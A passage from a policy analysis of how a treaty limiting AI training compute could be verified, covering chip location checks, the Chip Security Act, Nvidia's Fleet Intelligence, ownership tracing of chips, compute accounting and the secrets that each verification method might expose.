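The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a US bill on location checks, puts their median accuracy at about 60 miles (97 kilometres) and describes this as nearly perfect for identifying the country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, which is mostly what American officials care about. But even the better figure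 may not be enough to tell the Malaysian state of Johor from Singapore, which is just across a narrow strait. If Malaysia and Singapore both had ceilings, inspectors would still have to visit the sites.

CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* compares several methods and recommends signal checks backed by physical inspections. According to the report, these checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. The report also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Under a treaty, China and the United States would both have to accept that party.

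The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the department would have up to a year to do so and could choose among several mechanisms, including signal checks and "periodic" site audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could remove incriminating equipment before a predictable audit. This objection is sound and applies equally to treaty inspections.

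Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which Congress still had to pass. The bill now requires location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the department might not insist on signal checks.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether such tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

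Nvidia announced on 30 November that smaller cloud providers outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify a chip's identity and location during American audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Those chips probably make up no more than a few per cent of the world's AI capacity. Nvidia has not given a starting date or said what happens to providers that refuse, so the announcement is better evidence that tracking is technically possible than that it will catch smugglers.

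### Tracing chips to owners

Researchers have traced far more computing capacity to owners than to buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten summarise two datasets from Epoch AI.

| | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI chips worldwide | 20.2 | 100 per cent |
| Traced to a named owning company | 15.7 | 78 per cent |
| In identified facilities | about 3.0 | 15 per cent |

Koopmanschap and Barten refer to chips, but Epoch AI measures ownership in H100-equivalents, so the totals are probably in that unit.

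Epoch AI searched only for large facilities and confirmed details of each with permits, company documents or satellite images. A search that included medium-sized sites would have found more, so the difference between 78 and 15 per cent does not prove that owners are easier to verify.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses a much less demanding method to estimate ownership, relying on company disclosures and outside analysts' estimates. For the largest customers, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statement that four or five companies provide about half of its data centre revenue, uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them, and checks the result against their capital spending. This is a sensible way to estimate a market, but nobody has matched individual chips to their owners. An inspector enforcing an owner cap would need invoices, serial numbers and company registers.

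The method also works best for the most visible companies. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that share applies to the same 20.2 million, these five account for about 14.3 million of the 15.7 million traced to owners. The five companies publish accounts and would find it difficult to hide a large purchase.

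The remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents are more likely to be a problem. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is not very reassuring, because a cluster of that size could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days.

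Investigators would also have to find out who is behind the registered names. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, had to map the corporate structure behind a single $4.6 billion chip importer for a study of how restricted chips reach China. Under an owner cap, officials might have to do similar work on hundreds of companies, some in countries that would not open their registers.

### Measuring use

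To check compliance with a user cap, inspectors could start with providers' bills and the customer checks that US law now requires exporters to record. But they would have to add up each customer's rentals from every provider in the world. Public estimates fall far short of this, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a dataset launched in September, covers only five leading developers.

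Inspectors checking a limit on training runs also have to know what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records the work on its chips and then shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a prohibited run.

Take the earlier example of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The share of chip time that the operator may leave unexplained is:

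allowed share = limit on training runs ÷ total possible operations.

The operator could leave almost a third of the time unexplained under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 0.3 per cent under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The records could be false, so inspectors might repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code or data, but they say building one would be difficult. They also doubt that measuring power use would reliably distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to disguise the training.

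Hardware could provide stronger evidence. In one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip saves samples of its memory and checks whether they match the declared work. A protective case destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but most of the methods in their study need years of research first. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is much more limited. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it can confirm that recent chips are genuine and correctly configured, but this does not show what they are computing.

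Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including efficient training across many small sites and secret military work. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about an agreement needed soon, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. The two studies agree more than they seem to, since counting chips is much easier than proving what the chips have computed.

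### What a rival would learn

Greater transparency makes a treaty easier to verify but can expose military, commercial and personal secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. The table lists the main risks and how soon each method could be in use.

| Method | Available | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | now | little that it could not already see |
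| Site inspections | now, with access | layout, equipment and weaknesses in security |
| Power records | now, with the utility's help | when large jobs start and stop |
| Location signals | in limited use; security against states needs work | each chip's approximate location |
| Purchase and company records | now, but incomplete | suppliers, investors and plans to expand |
| Customer and billing records | now, but incomplete | who is working on large projects, including armed forces |
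| Repeating work or checking memory | after years of development | code, data or model weights, if the protection fails |

Checks on place reveal mostly physical facts, but these can still be sensitive. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres showed that such sites can be targets, and a list of declared sites with coordinates would help an attacker find them. Large sites are already visible from space, so a government reveals less by declaring them than by declaring small ones.

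Location signals could reveal less than an inspection, because the servers that check location need only a chip's identity and response time. How much is revealed depends on who runs the system. Fleet Intelligence sends technical data from the customer's servers to a service that Nvidia runs, which the operators of a Chinese military data centre would be very unlikely to accept.

Customer records are more sensitive because they can reveal a secret project even if inspectors never see its code. Providers could identify each customer to inspectors by an ID number, report the customer's total capacity, and disclose the name only if that total approached the cap. All providers would have to use the same ID number for the same customer, so a trusted body would need to hold the full list of names.

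Repeating a training run could expose the model, so Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre that would run the checks and release only the result. Each government would have to assume that the other was looking for a hidden channel, and both would have to inspect the centre's hardware and software closely enough to rule one out.
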